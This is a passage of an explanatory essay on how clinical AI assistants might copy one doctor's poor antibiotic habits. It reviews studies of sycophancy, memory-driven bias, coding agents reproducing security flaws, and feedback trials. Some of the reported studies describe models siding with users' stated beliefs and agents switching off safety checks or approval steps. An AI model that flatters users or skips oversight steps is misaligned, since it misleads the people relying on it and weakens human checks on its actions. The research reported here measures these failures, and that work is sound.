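With the expert's notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone. With the misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often. The effects differ in size partly because a model could gain by copying the expert's list, whereas the misleading list could hurt only if the model dropped a correct diagnosis it would have included on its own. The 5.4-point drop is also an average, and the models varied widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

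The models repeated harmful steps too. Clinicians had graded each step by how badly it could hurt the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, the average model repeated, at least once, 58% of the steps that could cause mild harm and 32% of those that could cause death. These figures include steps that a model might have suggested without seeing the clinician's notes. Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting proposed 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but seeing the notes raised its overlap with them by no more than about half a percentage point. For GPT-4o, the increase was 34 points.

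A doctor could easily miss this kind of copying, because the assistant presents her idea as part of its own analysis and it looks like a second opinion. If Dr A mentions that she is thinking of an antibiotic and the assistant's plan then includes one, she may take this as confirmation, although the assistant might not have suggested it if she hadn't mentioned it.

Making a model harder to persuade is only a partial solution, because it may also reject needed corrections. In another part of the experiment, Lopez and colleagues argued with the models about their final diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted the correct diagnosis every time it had started with a wrong one, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a needed correction only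 26% to 28% of the time. An assistant that behaved like these versions of GPT-5 would resist Dr A's mistakes, but it would also tend to dismiss Dr B when she explained why her patients need the drug.

Adding a warning to the prompt was simpler and worked better. The warning described the clinician as inexperienced, said she was not confident in her reasoning, or did both. In the three models tested, these prompts recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert notes. They also cut the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half its runs from 24.2% to 1.2%. They were less reliable against the most dangerous steps, especially in GPT-5. A doctor acting out of habit may feel sure of herself, so the developer would probably have to add the warning for her.

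### When the system stores a profile or memories

A profile can affect an answer even if the user expresses no opinion in the question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a test called PRISK and ran it on 13 models. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, or with both. The profile gave ten facts, including the user's age, job, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The conversations were synthetic and covered topics close to the question, but contained nothing that would answer it.

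The table gives the average scores of the 13 models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a lower score means that personalization changed the answers more.

| What the score measures | No user information | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Offering the options useful to this user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Staying balanced instead of siding with the user | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

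Wang and colleagues report an average "degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% on the three measures. These figures are how many points each measure fell, on average, with both kinds of user information compared with none. They are not the percentage of answers that were wrong.

Some of the drops in score are also less serious than they look. A model given no information about the user can hardly mention irrelevant details about her, so that score starts at 100 almost by definition. In one case, a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly, then compared GDP to crime statistics because of his old job. The comparison lowered the model's score but didn't harm him.

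The loss of useful options is more worrying. For open questions that asked for advice, the researchers pooled a model's suggestions across 50 invented users and judged which would be useful to each user. When the model had a user's profile and memories, it left out more than half of the suggestions judged useful to that user. A doctor who asked what else might explain a patient's cough would be badly served by an assistant that narrowed its list this way, though nobody tested that.

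The measure of balance comes closest to Dr A's problem. When the researchers reversed the user's stated preference, 94.8% of the responses switched sides, so the models were responding to the preference itself and not just to the presence of extra text. But this part of the test covered matters on which people can take sides. On questions from standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%.

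Models were also asked to consider whether the user information was necessary before answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details from 16 to 91, but its score for balance only from about 1 to 43. It is evidently easier to stop a model from mentioning a user's details than to stop those details from influencing its answer.

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stored beliefs more directly. The researchers gave six models 200 tasks that called for an objective answer, with and without memories of what the user believed. Four memory systems stored and retrieved these memories. Another AI model rated how far each answer gave in to the user's beliefs, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as a failure.

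Zhang and colleagues report that models failed 19.3% of the time without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% of the time with it, depending on the memory system. Averaging their results for individual models gives a slightly higher range with memory, 39.8% to 45.1%. One small model, Qwen-3-8B, did especially badly, with its failure rate rising from 30.5% to as much as 90%. The average for the other models still about doubled, from 17% to between 32% and 36%. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 2.5% to about 8%, so a memory system that causes serious trouble in one model may cause little in another.

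The researchers also tested whether stored memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a wish to save effort, affected the models' actions. The models had to set up professional tasks with software tools, where a hasty choice might switch off a safety check or an approval step. Averaged over the six models, the failure rate rose from 39% without memory to between 61% and 76% with it. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives a much lower rate without memory, 5.1%. Still, the result suggests that a model can apply a general description of someone to decisions it should not affect.

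Zhang and colleagues propose a filter that blocks memories unsuited to the task, such as a user's medical history when she is writing a work email. In one setup, it reduced this kind of leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%. But the filter might not stop Dr A's assistant from retrieving her past cases of patients with colds, because those cases seem relevant to the next patient with a cold.

A third experiment found much larger losses of accuracy on factual questions, but its instructions probably caused many of them. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a user's past conversations, or a summary of them, and asked 250 factual questions. The personalized models answered 9% to 40% correctly, depending on the model and the method. The researchers then used a detector to find answers that the history was distorting and removed the history's effect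 inside the model. Accuracy rose to between 58% and 86%, so the models were able to answer many of the questions they had missed.

However, the prompts told the models to answer from the chat history, and the researchers had picked questions that resembled the history but could not be answered from it. A model that followed the instruction would often fail even if it knew the answer. The histories also did not contain the user's mistaken beliefs, so the experiment shows that irrelevant history can distract a model, but not that the model adopted anyone's errors.

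Sun, Zhan and colleagues also had small models play students and larger ones play teachers. Students with personalized teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average than those with ordinary teachers. But the researchers instructed the ordinary teachers to explain in detail, step by step, and the personalized ones to answer concisely from the chat history. This difference in teaching style could account for some or all of the gap.

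### Why one experiment found almost no effect

Kelley and Riedl then tested whether a user profile makes models more likely to accept a wrong belief. They repeated their philosophy and law questions, including the sentence stating the wrong belief, and placed above each one a short profile with a randomly chosen age, education, job status and personality. The profile did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with the wrong answer in philosophy, or seven of the nine in law. Average accuracy fell by about one further point in each subject. In law, Mistral Small agreed with the user less often with the profile (57.2%) than without it (67.8%).

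This appears to contradict the other results, but the experiments added different things.

| Experiment | What personalization added | Did this include the user's view on the question? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A profile with a stated preference | Yes, in the test of balance | Balance fell from 87 to 31 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stored beliefs | Yes | Failures roughly doubled |
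| Sun, Zhan and colleagues | Related conversations and an instruction to use them | No | 9% to 40% of factual answers correct |
| Kelley and Riedl | A random personality sketch | No, the user had already stated it in both versions | Little change in agreement |

Suppose Dr A's profile says that she thinks most colds need antibiotics. Zhang and colleagues in effect compared an assistant given this line with one that was not. Kelley and Riedl compared two assistants that had both just been given this opinion by Dr A herself, one of which had also been told that she was 45 and outgoing. Unsurprisingly, these extra details had little further effect. The two results are compatible if the harm comes mainly from having the user's opinion in the prompt, whether she types it or a memory system adds it.

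The scoring method also matters. Kelley and Riedl's models had to answer the philosophy and law questions with a single letter, so a warmer or more hesitant tone could not lower their scores. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used AI judges to rate whole answers. In a sample of the PRISK results, human reviewers endorsed about 85% of the judge's sycophancy ratings.

Tone did change in Kelley and Riedl's own tests with open-ended answers. In debates, an AI judge rated the answer written with a personality sketch as more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. A description of Washington, DC, of about the same length made no difference. When people asked for personal advice, the sketch also made most models more emotionally supportive but less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

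A similar difference appeared in longer conversations, where one model defended a position against another over ten rounds of debate. Information about the challenger's personality did not make the defender significantly more likely to switch sides, but arguments full of the challenger's personal experiences did. A doctor who talks about losing a patient to pneumonia might therefore sway an assistant even if her profile would not.

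### When the system can see past work

Existing computer code is more like Dr A's record than a personality sketch is, because it shows what people did rather than what they believe. Coding agents are AI systems that explore a project's files, write new code and test it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these agents repeat security flaws they find in a project.

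The researchers took 20 places in real software projects where programmers had once introduced a serious memory flaw. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to rewrite it. The task was the same in two versions of the project, except that similar code elsewhere either included or lacked the necessary safeguard, such as a check that data will fit into the space reserved for it. They then ran a known attack on the result to see whether the flaw had returned.

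All five agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was flawed. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, showed the effect too. The comparison did not include neutral surrounding code, so some of the gap may come from good examples improving the agents' code.

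A second test separated the two by having three agents build 96 small web applications, either alone or in a folder beside finished applications they did not need to use. Compared with working alone, having flawed applications in the folder lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points, and having secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. The effect was smaller than in the real projects, probably because the agents could finish without reading the other code. The gain from secure applications shows that the tendency to imitate can also be useful, as it would be if an assistant retrieved the cases of a doctor with sound habits.

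The researchers then told the agents to follow the "structure and code style" of the existing applications. This made the agents copy more of both the flaws and the secure practices. For GLM 5.3, the loss from flawed neighbors rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and the benefit from secure neighbors grew for all three agents. The instruction mentioned only structure and style, but the agents also copied security decisions. A doctor who asked an assistant to write plans the way she usually does could run the same risk.

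Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached working alone and helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, but did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code, compared with the instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting much better at telling good examples from bad.

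The agents usually knew enough to recognize these mistakes. When the researchers later asked them to review their flawed code for bugs, they found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the choice instead, they said they had followed similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given afterwards may not identify the real cause, but this one fits the controlled comparison. An assistant could likewise recite the guideline on colds correctly if asked, yet still draft the antibiotic order that Dr A's record suggests. A separate check of the draft might catch many such errors, since the agents did much better at reviewing code than at writing it.

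An earlier experiment seemed to show that flawed examples have little effect on the code models write. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed six models either a flawed function (a short piece of code that does one job) or its corrected version, then had them write code. They used 200 functions. The flawed example increased the rate of flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, and no increase was statistically significant. Telling the models to mimic the example's pattern gave similar results.

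The two findings conflict less than they seem to. About 45% of the code in this experiment was flawed at baseline. With 200 functions in each version, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the web applications. Wu and colleagues also showed each model a single short example, whereas a coding agent searches a project and may find the same flaw in several places. In the web applications, when the models were told to follow existing style, showing them five neighbors instead of one increased both the harm and the benefit. An assistant that retrieves ten of Dr A's cold cases gives the model a consistent pattern, which it may be more likely to follow than one bad example.

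### From these experiments to one doctor's assistant

None of these experiments followed a clinical assistant as it adapted to one doctor over time. Lopez and colleagues gave models a clinician's notes on one case at a time, and the models retained nothing from one case to the next. Google DeepMind's five-day experiment, described earlier, followed the same users, but its chatbots talked with them about relationships.

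Direct evidence shows that models repeat errors from a clinician's notes about the current patient, that stored beliefs make them less objective, and that coding agents reproduce flaws from earlier code. The radiotherapy network described earlier also learned how each of four doctors outlined the area to treat, though nobody established that any of their outlines were mistakes. The coding results make it likely that an assistant would copy Dr A's prescribing from her past orders, but this is an inference, and medical advice could differ. For example, developers may have trained a model more heavily on antibiotic guidelines than on secure programming, or a record of prescriptions may influence it less than working code does.

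Researchers could test this without involving patients. They could give an assistant the records of a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for 70% of colds, then those of a doctor who prescribes them for 5%, and ask it about the same new cases each time. Repeating the test without any records would show whether the first doctor's records made the advice worse or the second doctor's made it better. Adding the guideline to the prompt would show whether the assistant followed the guideline or the doctor's records when they conflicted.

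Even if the assistant copies Dr A's habit, it will not necessarily strengthen it. Suppose she accepts its suggestion without further thought for 20% of her patients with colds and decides as usual for the rest. If it suggests antibiotics at her own rate of 70%, she will still prescribe them for 70%. If it suggests them every time, as the crude assistant in the first section did, her rate will rise to

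0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

A faithful copy can still hold her back when she tries to change. If she decides to cut her prescribing to 30% but the assistant keeps working from her old record, her rate will be

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%.

Her own decisions would have improved, but the assistant would keep adding some of the prescriptions she had meant to stop writing.

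## Whether feedback and reminders change habits

Dr A can decide to prescribe fewer antibiotics only if she realizes that she prescribes a lot of them. An assistant could tell her that she gives antibiotics to 70% of her patients with colds, while the most careful doctors in her region give them to 5%. It could then leave the decision to her, rather than copying her habit or overruling it.

This design applies a common standard but leaves the decision to the doctor. Dr B, whose patients need the drug, can look at the same figures and keep prescribing it. The design helps patients only if doctors who learn that they depart from the standard then change what they do. Researchers have run hundreds of trials to test whether they do.

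Health services use a method called audit and feedback, in which someone measures a professional's practice over a period, compares it with a target or with peers, and reports the result. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes an early success from 1956, when the American epidemiologist Paul Lembcke compared surgeons' records of major pelvic operations at one hospital. After the surgeons saw the data, they performed fewer operations that reviewers considered unjustified.

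The method assumes that someone can measure the quality of care quickly and accurately, and that professionals who learn of a gap will try to close it. It can fail if a doctor doesn't read her report, doesn't believe it, is satisfied with her result or can't work out what to do differently.

Feedback summarizes many past cases, and Ivers and Foy think doctors reflect on it best when no patient is in front of them. A reminder appears during a visit and concerns a single decision about that patient. An AI assistant could provide both, for example by sending Dr A a monthly summary of her prescribing and warning her when she is about to order an antibiotic for a cold.

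### How much feedback improves care

The latest edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* review, led by Ivers, covers 292 randomized studies. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of them. The feedback targeted prescribing in nearly half of the studies and test ordering in about a third.

The reviewers estimated the effect from 558 results in 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback and counted how often professionals did what they should. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. About a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. The weighted mean improvement was 6.2 points.

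The mean can be much higher than the median because a few large successes raise it. Suppose five results show gains of 0, 0, 3, 8 and 20 points. The median is 3 and the mean is 6.2. The reviewers also gave larger studies more weight in the mean than in the median, and adjusted the mean for studies that reported several results. The median better reflects what a typical attempt achieves, while the mean takes into account the chance of a large success.

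The table applies these gains to 100 of Dr A's patients with colds, assuming that she improves only by dropping unnecessary prescriptions.

| Effect of feedback | Patients treated correctly | Unnecessary prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 65 |
| Median gain, 2.7 points | 38 | 62 |
| Mean gain, 6.2 points | 41 | 59 |
| Upper-quartile gain, 8.6 points | 44 | 56 |

Matching the regional average would eliminate 40 unnecessary prescriptions, so even the best of these results would leave her far above her colleagues. She might improve more than the typical doctor, because feedback had larger effects where initial performance was low. But if a health service relied on feedback alone, most of her habit would probably remain.

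Small gains can be worthwhile when feedback is inexpensive. If 1,000 doctors like Dr A each saw 200 colds a year, the median gain would prevent 5,400 unnecessary prescriptions each year.

Some of the improvement may come from measures other than feedback. Professionals also received education in 56% of the study groups and reminders in 15%, and studies that added more of these measures tended to find larger effects. The reviewers judged 39% of the studies to be at high risk of bias and had moderate confidence in the average effect.

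The estimates have also shrunk from one edition to the next. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* (Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2014) lists medians of 7 points in the 2003 edition, 5 in 2006 and 4 in 2012. Feedback may not have become less effective, though. For their own analysis, Ivers and colleagues used only each trial's main outcome, whereas the latest edition includes every practice that a trial tried to change. Researchers probably choose a main outcome that they expect to improve.

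### Which kinds of feedback work better

The results vary widely, so the design of the feedback may matter as much as the decision to give it. Cochrane's reviewers compared studies with and without particular design features, adjusting for professionals' initial performance and the other help they received.

| Feature of the feedback | Relation to the size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Covers the individual's own practice, not the team's | Larger |
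| Compares her with top peers or a benchmark | Larger |
| Compares her with the average of all peers | No significant relation |
| Involves a local colleague she already knows | Larger |
| Includes an action plan | Larger |
| Develops the action plan together with her | No significant relation |
| Measures more aspects of care | No significant relation |
| Arrives repeatedly | Smaller |

It makes sense that the average is a weak target. If Dr A learns that her colleagues prescribe antibiotics for 30% of colds, she may aim for 30%, which is still far too high. A colleague who prescribes for 25% will learn that she is better than average and may see no reason to change. Both would see that they could do better if they were compared with the best prescribers.

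An action plan matters because a doctor can recognize a problem without knowing how to solve it. Dr A may accept that 70% is too high but not know what to say to a worried patient who expects a prescription. An assistant could draft the kind of patient handout described earlier.

The result for repetition is puzzling because Ivers and colleagues found the opposite in 2014. They estimated an effect of 27.6 points for weekly feedback and 7.5 for feedback given once, although only five comparisons involved weekly feedback. Both findings come mainly from comparing different trials, which also differed in other ways. For example, researchers may have repeated feedback more often when a habit was harder to change. A developer therefore can't determine from this evidence how often an assistant should report to Dr A.

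Cochrane's evidence extends only to June 2020, but later publications are consistent with it. *A pragmatic randomized trial of a primary care antimicrobial stewardship intervention* (2021) tested a combination of education, decision aids and feedback with 54 providers at six clinics in Toronto. The combination reduced the odds of an antibiotic prescription for respiratory and urinary infections by 22%. The same reduction in odds would lower Dr A's rate from 70% to about 65%.

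*Effectiveness of interactive dashboards to optimize prescribing in general practice* (2025) reviewed 14 studies of dashboards that let doctors explore their own prescribing data. Half found a significant effect on prescribing. Of the eight that targeted antibiotics, three found one, and all three combined the data with education. An assistant that only made Dr A's figures available might therefore achieve little.

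### An antibiotic trial and what happened after it ended

Some feedback works much better than the median. In 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues published an 18-month randomized trial of three ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing for colds and other respiratory infections that do not call for antibiotics. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

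In one method, peer comparison, clinicians learned from monthly emails whether they were among the top performers, those who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Another required clinicians who ordered an antibiotic to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. A third showed clinicians a list of other treatments when they began to prescribe an antibiotic.

Clinicians in the control group, who received none of the three interventions, cut their unnecessary prescribing by 11 percentage points. Clinicians who had to write a justification cut theirs by 7 points more than the control group did, and those who received peer comparisons by 5 points more. The list of alternatives had no significant effect. Dr A's assistant might therefore do more good by asking her why she wants an antibiotic than by suggesting alternatives.

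The researchers then switched everything off and checked the rates a year later. USC Price School gives the results for three of the groups.

| Group | Unnecessary antibiotics at the end of the trial | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14% | 12% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Prescribing rose again in both treated groups while it continued to fall in the control group. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, only the peer comparison group was still doing significantly better than the controls. This may be because asking doctors for a justification interrupts a habit only while the requests continue, whereas comparing them with the best prescribers can change their idea of what is normal. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, suggested that clinics might keep such measures permanently,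 since they cost little.

In a study of 29 primary care practices, clinicians also lost nearly half of their reduction in antibiotic prescribing after feedback stopped. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* (2024) reports that they prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before they received education and peer comparisons, 23.0% while they received them, and 28.9% in the 14 months afterward. The study had no separate control group for these comparisons, so other changes over the same years may have affected the rates.

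An assistant could keep giving feedback indefinitely at little cost. But if it also kept suggesting orders based on Dr A's old record, it would work against its own feedback, as in the example at the end of the previous section.

### Why falling rates can mislead

Researchers had tested the same three methods in a smaller trial before their main one. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) reports that prescribing for infections that clearly did not need antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. None of the three methods significantly affected this prescribing. It fell across the whole trial, perhaps because every clinician had completed an educational module or knew that researchers were watching.

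With rates already so low, a small trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from any one method. But the result shows that when prescribing drops after a hospital installs an assistant, the assistant may not be the cause. A hospital that had given all its doctors the same tool that year could have wrongly credited it with cutting unnecessary antibiotics by almost four-fifths.

Doctors can also improve a figure without improving care. Ivers and Foy describe gaming, in which people manipulate data to seem to meet a target, and tunnel vision, in which they neglect more important care that nobody measures. If Dr A's assistant counts how often she prescribes antibiotics for colds, she can lower the count by recording some colds as bacterial sinusitis. She would still prescribe antibiotics to the same patients, and the assistant could then learn from the false diagnoses in her records.

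Another problem is that routine records may lack the detail needed to judge whether care was appropriate. Ivers and Foy warn that doctors may lose confidence in feedback based on such data. Dr B would have good reason to, because her record omits why her patients need antibiotics, so her assistant would report every month that she prescribes far too many. If she stopped reading the reports, she would also miss any that were right.

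Comparisons can also make doctors unhappy without changing their practice. In 2022, Joseph Reiff and colleagues published an experiment with 199 primary care doctors at UCLA's health system. Doctors who saw how their preventive care compared with their colleagues' did not improve significantly, but they reported lower job satisfaction and more burnout. Dr A's assistant could show her the results privately and include a practical next step, though nobody knows whether that would prevent the harm.

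### An AI that checks each visit

With feedback, time passes between when clinicians learn about a habit and when they see their next patient. AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, is designed to catch errors during the visit. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. Whenever the clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and information about Penda's clinics. The model returns a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, or a red one for a serious concern. Clinicians can ignore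 a yellow mark but have to read and acknowledge a red one before they continue, and they still make the final decision.

The tool adapts to the country and the clinic but not to the clinician, so it applies the same standard to everyone. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic prescription.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians rate the notes from a sample of 5,666, without telling them which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. About half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error, but that was about 7 fewer visits in 100 than without it, which is close to the average improvement Cochrane found from feedback.

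OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged only what clinicians had written down, and the tool encourages fuller notes, so some visits may have looked better because of the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

### The alerts needed feedback too

During the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's alerts left almost as many serious concerns unresolved as those who could not, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda checked the red alerts and found that most were good, but clinicians were often not acting on them.

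Penda's managers then began measuring how often each clinician finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. They told each one how she ranked among her peers, and many were surprised. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached people who were ignoring it. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed at about 40% among those without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display.

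These measures closely match the features that Cochrane linked to larger effects: individual data, comparison with peers and a trusted local colleague. The improvement cannot be credited to them alone, because Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month. It also did not fully hold for everyone, since the rate began to rise again toward the end of the study among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved.

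Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. This suggests they were avoiding some mistakes before the software flagged them. They may also have learned to word their notes to avoid alerts. Unlike the antibiotic trial, which switched off its reminders, the study did not test whether the improvement would last without the tool.

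### Better plans but no clear change in patients' health

In one case reported by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer in Nairobi named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

It is harder to show that such cases improve patients' health on average. In Korom's study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better after about a week, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

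*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test at 16 Penda clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

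Independent reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. Those improvements may still have been worthwhile, even without a clear benefit to patients. Few treatments failed in either group, so there was little room to improve, and Penda already gave its clinicians regular audits and feedback. Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits of better care. For example, if Dr A stopped prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, this measure would miss the reduction in bacterial resistance.

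The results for antibiotics are more discouraging. Clinicians prescribed them to 76% of patients with a fever when using the tool and 79% without it. Correct use of antibiotics did not differ significantly either. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of treating fever with antibiotics may be too ingrained for the tool to change, but the comparison included only 315 patients and could have missed a moderate change. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, perhaps because clinicians chose cheaper drugs.

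Part of the problem was again that clinicians did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinicians' responses justified in only 28.4% of cases. Some departures may have reflected facts that neither the software nor the experts could see, but such facts would have to be very common to explain so many departures.

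Patients may also reward the wrong decision. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given an inappropriate drug later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate drugs. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the study, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that Dr A's patients might be happier with an unnecessary prescription than without one. A developer who measured patients' satisfaction could conclude that her habit served them well.

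### When doctors accept a correction

Doctors seem to accept more help when a case is outside their usual work. In the experiment by Bergamaschi and colleagues described earlier, primary care doctors who had seen the AI's recommendation left 22.1% of their plans unchanged on ordinary clinic cases and 7.5% on specialist cases.

The benefit also differed by type of case. On specialist cases, 41.5% of plans moved to a better grade and 1.9% to a worse one, compared with 16.8% and 5.3% on clinic cases. The doctors knew more about the clinic cases, so advice had less room to improve their plans and was more likely to make a good plan worse. However, only five clinic plans and one specialist plan got worse, so the difference in harm could easily be due to chance. Dr A's strongest habit concerns colds, the most ordinary kind of clinic case.

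An assistant can try to persuade a doctor by showing her its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

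Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When they disagreed with the AI, their response depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the AI's answer.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
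| Physician right, AI wrong: kept her own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

When a citation seemed to support the AI, physicians accepted far more of its correct advice, but they also gave up most of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. Trusting the citations was reasonable on the whole, because on questions rated by three physicians, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three saw support in at least one citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not.

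Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary whether citations seemed supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more willing to see the citations as supporting it. The most worrying figure is also based on only 23 decisions.

A citation could help Dr A, whose habit conflicts with a sound guideline. But it could harm Dr B's patients if she gave up a correct decision because the assistant quoted a guideline that did not cover their condition. The physicians in the experiment saw only written questions, so the results cannot show how readily a doctor would disregard something she had observed herself. An assistant could reduce the risk by stating which patients the guideline covers and asking Dr B whether her patients differ before it recommends a change.
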